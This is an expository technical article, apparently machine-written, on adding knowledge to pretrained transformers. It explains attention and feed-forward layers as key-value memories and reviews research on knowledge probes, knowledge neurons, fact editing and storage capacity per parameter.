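# Adding external knowledge to pretrained language models with adapters, key-value memories and extended feed-forward layers

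## How a transformer computes, and the places where knowledge can be added

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, given the text around them. Training on a very large body of text ("pretraining") sets the network's parameters, or weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The network learns facts as well as grammar. For example, after processing enough sentences about Dublin, it will give "Dublin" a high probability after "The capital of Ireland is". But this knowledge has gaps and stops at the date of the training text. Since about 2019, one response has been to attach new parts to the pretrained model, such as vectors that stand for people and places, small trainable modules, or tables with millions of entries. Usually only the new parts are trained, and the original model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change.

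Nearly all of this work builds on the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*.

### From prompt to prediction

Given the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word is one token, the prompt has five. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. In the original transformer, these vectors had 512 components, and the model added a second vector to each one to mark the token's position, because nothing else in the calculation represented word order.

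From here on, the model holds one vector per token, called the hidden state, and a stack of layers updates it. The original design had six layers. Qwen3-8B, a downloadable model with 8.2 billion parameters, has 36, according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026). Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The model compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it may look at, and the match decides how much of each value enters the output:

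$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that sum to 1. The scores are first divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and a softmax over large scores puts almost all the weight on one token and leaves gradients too small to learn from.

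For example, suppose the query of "is" scores 0, 2, 0, 3 and 1 against "The", "capital", "of", "Ireland" and "is". The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.03, 0.23, 0.03, 0.62 and 0.08, so the output is mostly the value of "Ireland" with some of "capital" mixed in. A layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads" with their own matrices (8 in the original transformer, 32 in Qwen3-8B), and one more matrix combines the results. While generating text, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them.

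The feed-forward layer processes every token separately. In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, and leaving out the constant terms, it is

$$\text{FFN}(h)=f(hK^{\top})V=\sum_i f(h\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $f$ a simple function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The letters $K$ and $V$ return with a different meaning. In attention, the keys and values come from the tokens of the prompt. Here they are rows of two weight matrices, the same for every prompt. One key with its value makes a memory slot, and the model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 slots in each of its 16 layers. As their title indicates, they read these layers as memories.

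For adding knowledge, the important difference between the two formulas is that attention has a softmax, so raising one weight lowers the others, while each slot in the feed-forward layer is weighted only by its own match. The feed-forward layers also contain most of the parameters. With hidden states of length $d$, attention needs four $d \times d$ matrices, or $4d^2$ parameters, while the feed-forward layer typically has two $4d \times d$ matrices, or $8d^2$.

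The model adds the output of each step to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and rescales the result to keep the numbers in range. After the last layer, it multiplies the hidden state of "is" by a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and "Dublin" gets the highest one if the model predicts correctly.

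Current models keep this outline but change its parts. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a gated feed-forward layer, SwiGLU, as standard in open-weight models. In this layer each slot has two keys. One of the two matches is passed through $f$ and multiplied by the other, and the product scales the value. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes some models that replace the single feed-forward network with 128 "experts", of which 8 run for each token. Attention has changed more. *ArchSpace* (2026) gives a Qwen3.5 configuration in which only every fourth layer uses full attention, and the other three use a recurrent substitute that needs less computation. A method that adds keys and values to ordinary attention can be applied to fewer layers in such a model.

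The Ireland prompt suits a model that predicts the next word, such as those in the GPT series. In these models a token can attend only to itself and to tokens on its left. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained *BERT*, a transformer with versions of 110 and 340 million parameters, to fill in missing words instead. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, blanked out (masked) most of these, and had the model restore the originals. Filling the gap in "The capital of ___ is Dublin" requires the words on both sides, so BERT's tokens attend in both directions. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) repeated the training more carefully and found that the same design could perform much better than BERT had. Several of the first systems for adding knowledge started from these two models, so small masked-word models are common in the older results.

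### Triples, and two tests of stored knowledge

Much of the knowledge that researchers have tried to add comes as triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A database of triples is called a knowledge graph, and Wikidata is the usual example. Whitehouse (2024), in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, calls triples the most widely used form of knowledge for language modelling.

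The field's first standard test, a probe called LAMA, also used triples. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) wrote one sentence template per relation, filled in the subject and left a gap for the object, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, and the usual score is the share of facts for which the right word comes first. LAMA's largest part has about 34,000 Wikidata facts across 41 relations. The table compares BERT-large, without further training, with a baseline that ignores the subject and always guesses the relation's most common objects.

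| Type of relation | BERT-large, right first time | Commonest-object guess |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (capital of) | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| Many-to-one | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Many-to-many | 24.3% | 22.0% |
| All 41 relations | 32.3% | 22.0% |

The total score combines very different results across relations. The model clearly holds facts such as capitals, but for many-to-many relations it barely beats a guess that ignores the subject. Petroni and colleagues add that the score is a lower bound, because other wordings sometimes work better, and that a right answer may reflect only words that often occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) followed up with altered versions of the test. One version inserts a negation, which should change the answer. Another puts a misleading word before the sentence, such as "Talk?" before one about what birds can do, and the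 answer should stay the same.

A blank in the middle of a sentence is also awkward for a model that sees only the text to its left, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that this format can underestimate such models. Plain questions avoid the problem. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used T5, a model that turns input text into output text. They trained it further on question-answer pairs and tested it without supplying any documents, a task they named closed-book question answering after the kind of exam. On Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, the score rose from 25.9 with 220 million parameters to 32.6 with 11 billion. On the TriviaQA test set, it rose from 29.1 to 50.1, and to 60.5 after extra pretraining in which the model filled in missing names and dates.

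Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that had been marked wrong on Natural Questions and found that only 62% were wrong. The rest were correct but worded differently from the answer key, correct but missing from it, or replies to questions with no fixed answer. They also pointed out that ordinary training does not guarantee that a model learns a given fact, and that there is no direct way to update or remove a fact afterwards. The methods in this field try to get around that difficulty.

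Both tests date from an earlier generation of models, but researchers still use them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) checks what they measure by comparing ordinary models with models trained on anonymised text. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, anonymising the text cut the LAMA score from 40.3 to 3.8 and the closed-book score on SQuAD, another question set, from 39.7 to 1.9. So the scores depend on facts learned in training, and general language skill alone yields very low scores.

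### Retraining and long prompts

One way to add facts is to keep training the model on text that contains them. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining all of a model's parameters as slow and resource-intensive. It also reports a 2024 estimate that the number of facts a model can memorise grows only linearly with its size, which would make it nearly impossible to fit everything in Wikidata into the weights by ordinary pretraining.

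The other objection is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a network trains on something new. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) gives the standard explanation, which is that training on task B changes the weights that task A depended on.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They wrote twenty of these facts into Qwen3-4B, one after another. For each fact they trained an adapter, a small module attached to a frozen model, and merged it into the weights. They used LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. When the training text merely repeated each fact, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the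 first nineteen. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. How well the model retained a fact depended on the training text for later facts, while the text for the fact itself made no clear difference. The original model correctly answered 91% when given the fact in its prompt, though the grading was more lenient.

A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still retain some of what it learned. In the same experiments, the model trained on repeated statements lost the ability to answer any question about some facts. The median fact in this group still kept 69% of the likelihood gain from training. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on invented biographies and then only on new ones. For some choices of new biographies, recall of an old set collapsed, partly recovered without further training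 on that set, and then went into a slower, lasting decline. They trace the collapse to a shift of all the old hidden states in a common direction, which blocks recall without erasing the facts.

The 91% is a strong argument for leaving the weights alone and putting the text in the prompt. Most deployed systems do this, often through retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant passages and places them before the question. Supplying text also helps models that already hold many facts. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every model tested became more accurate when given a passage with the answer, though the relative gain shrank as the models grew.

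When knowledge is added through the prompt, the number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. A document of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons per head, and Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32), so it makes about 58 billion comparisons before the first word of the answer. A KV cache avoids repeating this work if the same document is used again, but the model must process a different document from scratch. Prompt length is also limited. Qwen3-8B accepts 32,768 tokens, or 131,072 with an extension, and a knowledge graph with millions of triples exceeds both limits.

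### Where a new part can go

A third option, besides storing knowledge in the weights or putting it in the prompt, is to insert it into the computation as vectors or matrices. The Ireland prompt example covered four places where this can happen.

- At the input embeddings, one can put extra vectors in front of the prompt, like words with no spelling, or add an entity vector (a learned vector for one person, place or thing) to the embedding of "Ireland".
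- Between layers, a module can compute a correction from the hidden state $h$ and an entity vector $e$ and add it, so that $h$ becomes $h+g(h,e)$.
- In attention, one can append extra keys $K'$ and values $V'$ to those of the prompt, and every query is then compared with both.
- In the feed-forward layer, one can add slots, which gives $f(hK^{\top})V+f(hK'^{\top})V'$.

The softmax makes the last two behave differently. If one outside key that also scores 3 is added to the invented scores, the weight on "Ireland" drops from 0.62 to 0.38, because the new key reduces the weight on every token of the prompt. An irrelevant key with a high score therefore does damage both by adding its own value to the output and by reducing the contribution of the prompt's tokens. A new feed-forward slot leaves the other terms of the sum unchanged, but it can still do harm because its value goes into the hidden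 state that every later layer works on.

In *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) classify methods by where they add knowledge: embedding, attention, feed-forward, or "hybrid" for more than one of these. They have no separate class for additions to the hidden state, and put one such system, KnowLa, under hybrid. In their assessment, additions at the embeddings are the easiest to insert but act only indirectly, through all the layers above, while additions to attention allow lookup by content in a large bank but depend on the model's head structure. On their reading of the evidence, feed-forward additions go where the model stores its factual associations, but Huang and colleagues say that the layer does not select among entries by content. That claim seems to conflict with the formula, in which $f(h\cdot k_i)$ selects entries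 by content. It fits methods that spread new knowledge over a whole weight matrix better than methods that add separate slots.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues distinguish how a method makes the added object, $\phi$, from how that object enters the computation. An acquisition operator $\mathcal{A}$ produces $\phi$ from a source of knowledge $S$ ($K$ in the survey), so that $\phi=\mathcal{A}(S)$, or revises it as new evidence $z_t$ arrives, so that $\phi_t=\mathcal{A}(\phi_{t-1},z_t)$. An augmentation operator $\mathcal{C}$ then combines $\phi$ with the model's weights when the model runs.

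LoRA shows why it is useful to distinguish the augmentation rule from the way its parameters are produced. LoRA always replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are the two thin matrices. These matrices can be trained on a document over many steps, or a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another network or adapter) can generate them in a single pass. The model that answers the question runs identically in both cases, but the time needed to add a document and the kinds of error to expect differ considerably.

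The scheme excludes ordinary fine-tuning, because the update is merged into the model's weights and leaves no separate object to attach or remove. It also excludes the KV cache of a prompt, which is a by-product of reading text. Huang and colleagues still recommend plain text in the prompt for quoting exactly, tracing a claim to its source, and deleting or correcting a single item. They rate resource requirements roughly, as low, medium or high, because the original papers rarely report comparable figures.

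## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The case for adding facts to feed-forward layers depends on what these layers already do. Geva and colleagues treat each slot as a key that responds to some pattern in the text and a value that then pushes the prediction towards certain words. Any feed-forward layer can be described this way algebraically, even one with random weights, so only experiments can show whether the slots of a trained layer hold anything like a fact.

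### A layer with two slots

In the layer's formula, $f(hK^{\top})V$, the product $hK^{\top}$ gives a score for how well $h$ matches each key, and $f$ turns each score into a coefficient $m_i=f(h\cdot k_i)$. Multiplying the coefficients by $V$ gives the output, a weighted sum of the values, $\sum_i m_i v_i$.

Take a layer with two slots and hidden states of length 2. The hidden state is $h=(1,2)$, the keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, the values are $(3,0)$ and $(0,5)$, and $f$ is ReLU. The matches are

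$$h\cdot k_1=1\cdot 1+2\cdot 0=1,\qquad h\cdot k_2=1\cdot 0+2\cdot(-1)=-2$$

ReLU keeps the 1 and sets the −2 to zero, so the output is $1\cdot(3,0)+0\cdot(0,5)=(3,0)$. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, with vectors Paris $=(1,0)$ and Rome $=(0,1)$. The output's dot product is 3 with Paris and 0 with Rome, so the layer pushes the prediction towards Paris.

The model then adds this output to the hidden state. Before the layer, $h$ scored 1 for Paris and 2 for Rome, and a softmax would have given Rome 73% of the probability. The one active slot changes the hidden state to $(4,2)$, which makes Paris the prediction with 88%.

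Earlier "neural memory" networks used almost the same formula, with a softmax in place of $f$. With a softmax, the toy layer would give its two slots weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and output about $(2.86, 0.24)$, so the slot that does not match would still contribute a little. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Vaswani and colleagues with noticing the resemblance when they introduced the transformer. It also describes a 2019 design that moved the feed-forward weights into attention as a fixed set of trained keys and values. That design worked, but, as Geva and colleagues remark, it reveals little about what the slots of an ordinary transformer contain.

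### What activates the keys

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They sampled 160 keys, ten from each layer. For each key, they ran the training sentences through the model and measured after every word how strongly the key matched the text so far, so "I love dogs" gave three texts: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They kept the 25 texts with the strongest match. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled them "shallow" (repeated wording) or "semantic" (a shared topic).

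| Layer of the key | Pattern in its strongest matches | One of the matching texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | Being part of something | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 16 | Television shows | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

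The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted a pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the texts often shared their last word, and semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards. A test without human judgement supported this difference between layers. For 1,600 keys, the researchers deleted the first, the last or a random word from the texts that matched each key most strongly. Deleting the last word weakened the match most, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers.

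This shows only what a key responds to most strongly. In a typical input, 10% to 50% of a layer's slots were active, so the average slot also responds to many texts that nobody annotated. The annotators also had no baseline of texts selected with random vectors. The patterns in the table are phrases and topics, not specific facts such as the capital of Ireland.

### Reading the values as words

To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues treated it as the model's final hidden state, multiplying it by the output matrix and taking the word with the highest score. They then checked whether that word came next in the text that most strongly matched the slot's key. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word picked at random.

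That is far above chance, but even in the layer where it is highest, more than 96% of the slots have no such match. The clearest matches are in slots that complete stock phrases. One slot in layer 15 responds to texts like "owing in large" and has "part" as its top word, which was the correct next word for 92% of the 50 texts that activate the slot most strongly.

A single slot also rarely determines the layer's prediction. In at least 68% of the inputs tested, the top word of the layer's output differed from the top word of every individual value. When a slot's top word matched the output's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. A new slot must therefore influence the output through a sum that includes hundreds of other values.

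Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at more than the top word. Let $e_w$ be the output vector of word $w$. When slot $i$ adds $m_iv_i$ to the hidden state, it adds $m_i(e_w\cdot v_i)$ to the score of $w$. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the slot multiplies the word's share of the probability, before normalisation, by

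$$\exp\big(m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)\big)$$

In the toy layer, the first slot multiplies the odds of Paris against Rome by $e^3$, or about 20. The input determines only $m_i$. Since $e_w\cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, one can rank the vocabulary for each value without running any text through the model.

Annotators searched the 30 top words of each sampled value for themes shared by at least four words. This time they also annotated random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values, as a control. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top words belonged to a theme, against 22.7% for the random vectors, whose only themes were groups of names. In GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top words. The themes appeared in lower layers as well as upper ones, unlike the agreement with next words.

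The 2022 study also corrected the team's 2020 suggestion that a feed-forward layer might work by ruling out the leading candidate word. The team tracked the ten strongest slots in each layer and found that words reach the top because a few slots push them up strongly. Words that lose the top place mostly get scores near zero from these slots, which means that other words have overtaken them.

An intervention gives the best evidence that the themes affect the model's output. The researchers picked ten GPT-2 values whose top words were positive, such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. However, the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

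The approach has held up well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into interpretable parts, and finds it nearly as interpretable. But a theme such as drinks is broader than a single fact, and neither study by Geva's group looked for the slots responsible for one particular fact.

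### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons linked to particular facts in the 110-million-parameter version of BERT. A "neuron" is the coefficient $m_i$ of one slot, and this model has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers. Dai and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes when the model fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

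Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when a neuron has activation $w$ and everything else in the input stays the same, and let $\bar w$ be the activation the neuron normally has for this sentence. Its attribution score is

$$\text{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation goes from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in the answer's probability. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact score for a single neuron is $P(\bar w)-P(0)$. A score of 0.1 therefore means that setting this neuron alone to zero would lower the probability of the right answer by ten percentage points.

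A neuron with a high score may have nothing to do with the fact, since it might respond to the word "of" or prepare the model for a noun. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the search over paraphrases, using between eight and nine wordings per relation on average. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. From these, they kept only the neurons that appeared for most of the wordings. They first set that minimum share at 70%, then adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

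They did this for 27,738 facts. The comparison method in the table used the same filter but ranked neurons by how active they were, regardless of the answer.

| | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by activity |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability with the neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
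| Change with their activation doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The filter was tuned to give between two and five neurons per fact, so that number is not a finding. The drop after suppression also partly follows from how the neurons were chosen, since the score selects neurons whose suppression hurts the answer. The other rows are better evidence, because nothing in the procedure forces facts with different relations to use different neurons, and doubling the activation goes beyond the range over which the score was computed.

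In a further test on text from the web, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of their fact, with the object blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences found by searching for the subject alone. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the method identified two neurons in the upper layers. They responded strongly to sentences calling Dublin the capital and weakly to tourist text that mentioned Dublin and Ireland without stating that relation.

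The percentages in the table are relative changes. If the right answer had a probability of 0.50, a 29% cut would bring it to about 0.36, which might still be the highest in the vocabulary. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts, and this is a harder test. For each neuron of a fact, they changed the value of its slot to

$$v_i-t+8t'$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the word vectors of the old and new answers. The new answer came first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered the same number of random neurons. They presented this as a proof of concept. For later work it established that one can write a word into a slot by hand and have the model produce it, at least some of the time.

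### The same search applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied this method to a grammatical rule rather than a fact. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a determiner agrees with its noun, as in "those horses" and "that horses", and searched BERT for the neurons responsible for choosing the right determiner. They found one neuron for the plural, which appeared for every noun tested with "these" or "those", and another for the singular, which appeared in 93% of the cases with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Both were in the upper layers, where the method also locates neurons for facts.

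Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that the grammatical category describes it only approximately.

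They then measured how often the intervention changes the model's choice. Accuracy on the determiner test fell from 100% to 94.8%, the largest effect on any of the agreement tests they report. For facts, they cite results in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that the feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", or tendencies to produce certain words after certain others, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

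The grammar result shows that the search will return a few neurons in the upper layers for almost anything the model predicts consistently, so finding such neurons is not evidence that the model stores facts in a special way. It does not show that facts are stored elsewhere, since one memory could hold both facts and grammar. The low success rates are stronger evidence against the idea that four neurons hold a fact, because they suggest that these neurons contribute to an answer that the rest of the network also supports.

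Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a later editing method that changes a feed-forward weight matrix in a layer chosen with the help of causal tracing (see the next section). When given the edited sentence, models edited with ROME produced the new answer with success rates of 96% or more. But after an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

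Whether a model must pass such tests to count as having knowledge is partly a question of definition. The practical lesson for adding facts is clearer and follows from the formula, in which a slot responds to hidden states that resemble its key. If "The capital of Canada is" and "Rome is the capital of" lead to very different hidden states, a slot made for one will not respond to the other. The critique does not count against adding slots as such, because a new value enters the sum in the same way wherever pretraining has put the old facts.

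Other researchers doubt that feed-forward layers are the main store of knowledge. Jia and colleagues present both this hypothesis and a rival one, that attention matters more for storing knowledge. They also describe work on "knowledge circuits", which traces a fact through connections between attention and feed-forward components. Experiments on storage capacity give some evidence that attention can store facts too.

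### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They invented people, gave each one a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and trained models from scratch on short biographies. Because the facts are random, the model cannot predict them from anything else, and the amount of information they contain can be calculated exactly. Specifying one of 200 cities takes $\log_2 200\approx 7.6$ bits. All of a person's attributes, including the pronoun, take 47.6 bits.

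A model that is only partly sure of an answer gets partial credit. The capacity ratio of a model with $P$ parameters, trained on $N$ people, is

$$R=\frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}}+N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

$N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's average losses on names and attributes are $p_1$ and $p_2$, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the model gives every correct attribute a probability of 1, $p_2=0$ and each person contributes $\log_2 S_0=47.6$ bits to the second term. If it gives all combinations equal probability, $p_2=\ln S_0$ and the second term is zero. The first term measures how much information the model stores about which names exist. With a million people, this is at most 7.3 bits per person.

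When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for GPT-2-style models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, regardless of depth and width. At 2 bits per parameter, storing facts about a million invented people, at about 55 bits each, takes some 27 million parameters. When training presented each fact 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training on questions, the models could use this knowledge to answer questions about the people.

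Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than they estimate for the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Ordinary training text is much less favourable than the biographies they used. When only one token in eight came from useful biographies and the rest were junk, the capacity for facts presented 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful texts with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The 2024 estimate that Wikidata is nearly impossible to fit into a model is also less optimistic. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating the size of closed models from what they know, cites that estimate as requiring about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

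In one of these experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li removed every feed-forward layer and trained the models again. With 1,000 presentations per fact, the remaining parameters, mostly in attention, still stored about 2 bits each. With 100 presentations, the number of bits per parameter fell by a factor of more than 1.5. So feed-forward layers are not the only layers that can store facts. Attention can too, though it seems to need more training. The experiment does not show where an ordinary model, which has both kinds of layer, stores its facts.

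A higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, who measured something else. Their models learned strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token of this kind carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits it would take to write down the training strings with the model's predictions as an aid, and subtracted this from the total. The difference is the amount that the model has memorised:

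$$\text{memorised bits}=H(x)-H(x\mid\hat\theta)$$

Here $H(x)$ is the information in the dataset $x$, and $H(x\mid\hat\theta)$ is the information still needed to specify $x$ given the trained model $\hat\theta$. As the dataset grows, the amount memorised rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equal to about 36,000 complete strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

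The two results are better kept separate, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the tokens that carry facts and checked that the models could answer questions about them. Morris and colleagues counted every token of meaningless strings and did not require the models to retrieve any of them in answer to a question. The figure also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test with random labels on its own small transformers and obtained about 0.78 bits per parameter. For estimating how many facts a new component might hold, 2 bits is the more relevant figure, and it assumes long training on clean data.

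### Building a fact-storing layer by formula

These capacities are hard to reconcile with storing one fact per slot. In the Wikipedia model that Geva's group studied, a slot has 2,048 parameters, half in its key and half in its value. At 2 bits per parameter, a slot could hold about 4,100 bits, enough for more than 500 facts such as a person's birth city. Using a whole slot for each fact would waste nearly all of that capacity. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to accounts that assign facts to individual neurons, and show how to construct a layer that stores facts more efficiently, without any training.

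They begin with an old device called a Hebbian memory. To store a set of facts, each with a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, one adds up the products of values and keys in a single matrix:

$$W=\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wx=\sum_j (k_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

If $x$ is the key of fact $i$ and the keys have length 1, the correct value gets a weight of 1. Every other value gets a weight of $k_j\cdot k_i$, which is small if the keys are nearly orthogonal but is seldom zero. With many facts, the contributions from these other values add up and obscure the correct value.

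Squaring the matches reduces the problem. A match of 0.1 becomes 0.01, while a match of 1 stays at 1. Garcia and colleagues approximate the squares with a simplified gated feed-forward layer, which multiplies each neuron's two matches without applying $f$ first:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=B\,(Ax\odot Gx)$$

The matrices $A$ and $G$ are filled with random numbers. Each fact's key $k_j$ produces a pattern of activity $\phi(k_j)=Ak_j\odot Gk_j$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. To store the fact, one adds $v_j\,\phi(k_j)^{\top}$ to $B$. This spreads each fact over all the neurons.

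The layer answers correctly if its output scores higher with the right value than with any other. The smallest lead over all the facts is called the margin. For $F$ facts, $m$ neurons and vectors of length $d$ that are spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that

$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 comes from the right value and the square root from cross-talk. The margin stays positive as long as $md$, which is proportional to the number of parameters, grows in step with $F\log F$. No design can improve on this rate if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, because matching $F$ keys to $F$ possible values takes $F\log_2 F$ bits of information. With one neuron per fact, the layer would need about $F\times d$ parameters instead.

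This result concerns the rate of growth, but constant factors also matter in practice. The best version of the construction, which fits its matrices to the actual keys and values, still needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an ordinarily trained layer. The best earlier construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the new one. Hidden states in real models also cluster in certain directions, which is less favourable than the theorem assumes. The formula for that case includes penalties for crowded keys and values.

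This kind of distributed memory would explain some of the evidence on knowledge neurons. If a fact is spread over many neurons, silencing the four most important ones should weaken the answer without removing it, which is roughly what Dai and colleagues saw. The same neuron could also be involved in several unrelated things. But Garcia and colleagues prove only that a layer can store facts this way, and they leave the question of whether pretrained models do so to future work.

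Their experiments also show that a memory inserted into a transformer must tolerate inexact keys, because other words in the text always disturb the hidden state that attention delivers. When the researchers placed a fact-storing layer in a one-layer transformer, the layer had stored every fact by the time its margin became positive, but the whole model answered reliably only once the margin was well above zero. The disturbances grew with the number of irrelevant words in the input.

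With a sufficient margin, one can change the model's stored facts by replacing the whole layer. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to retrieve facts about books and their authors from a frozen feed-forward layer, then swapped in a new layer with 10% of the facts changed. The swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines success on the changed facts, preservation of the others and robustness to paraphrase. AlphaEdit, the strongest existing editing method they tried, scored 0.550. But the swap had an advantage because the transformer was trained from the start to retrieve these facts from a separate layer. A model pretrained on ordinary text doesn't store its facts separately from the rest of its weights.

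## How a model recalls a fact, and whether the fact has a location

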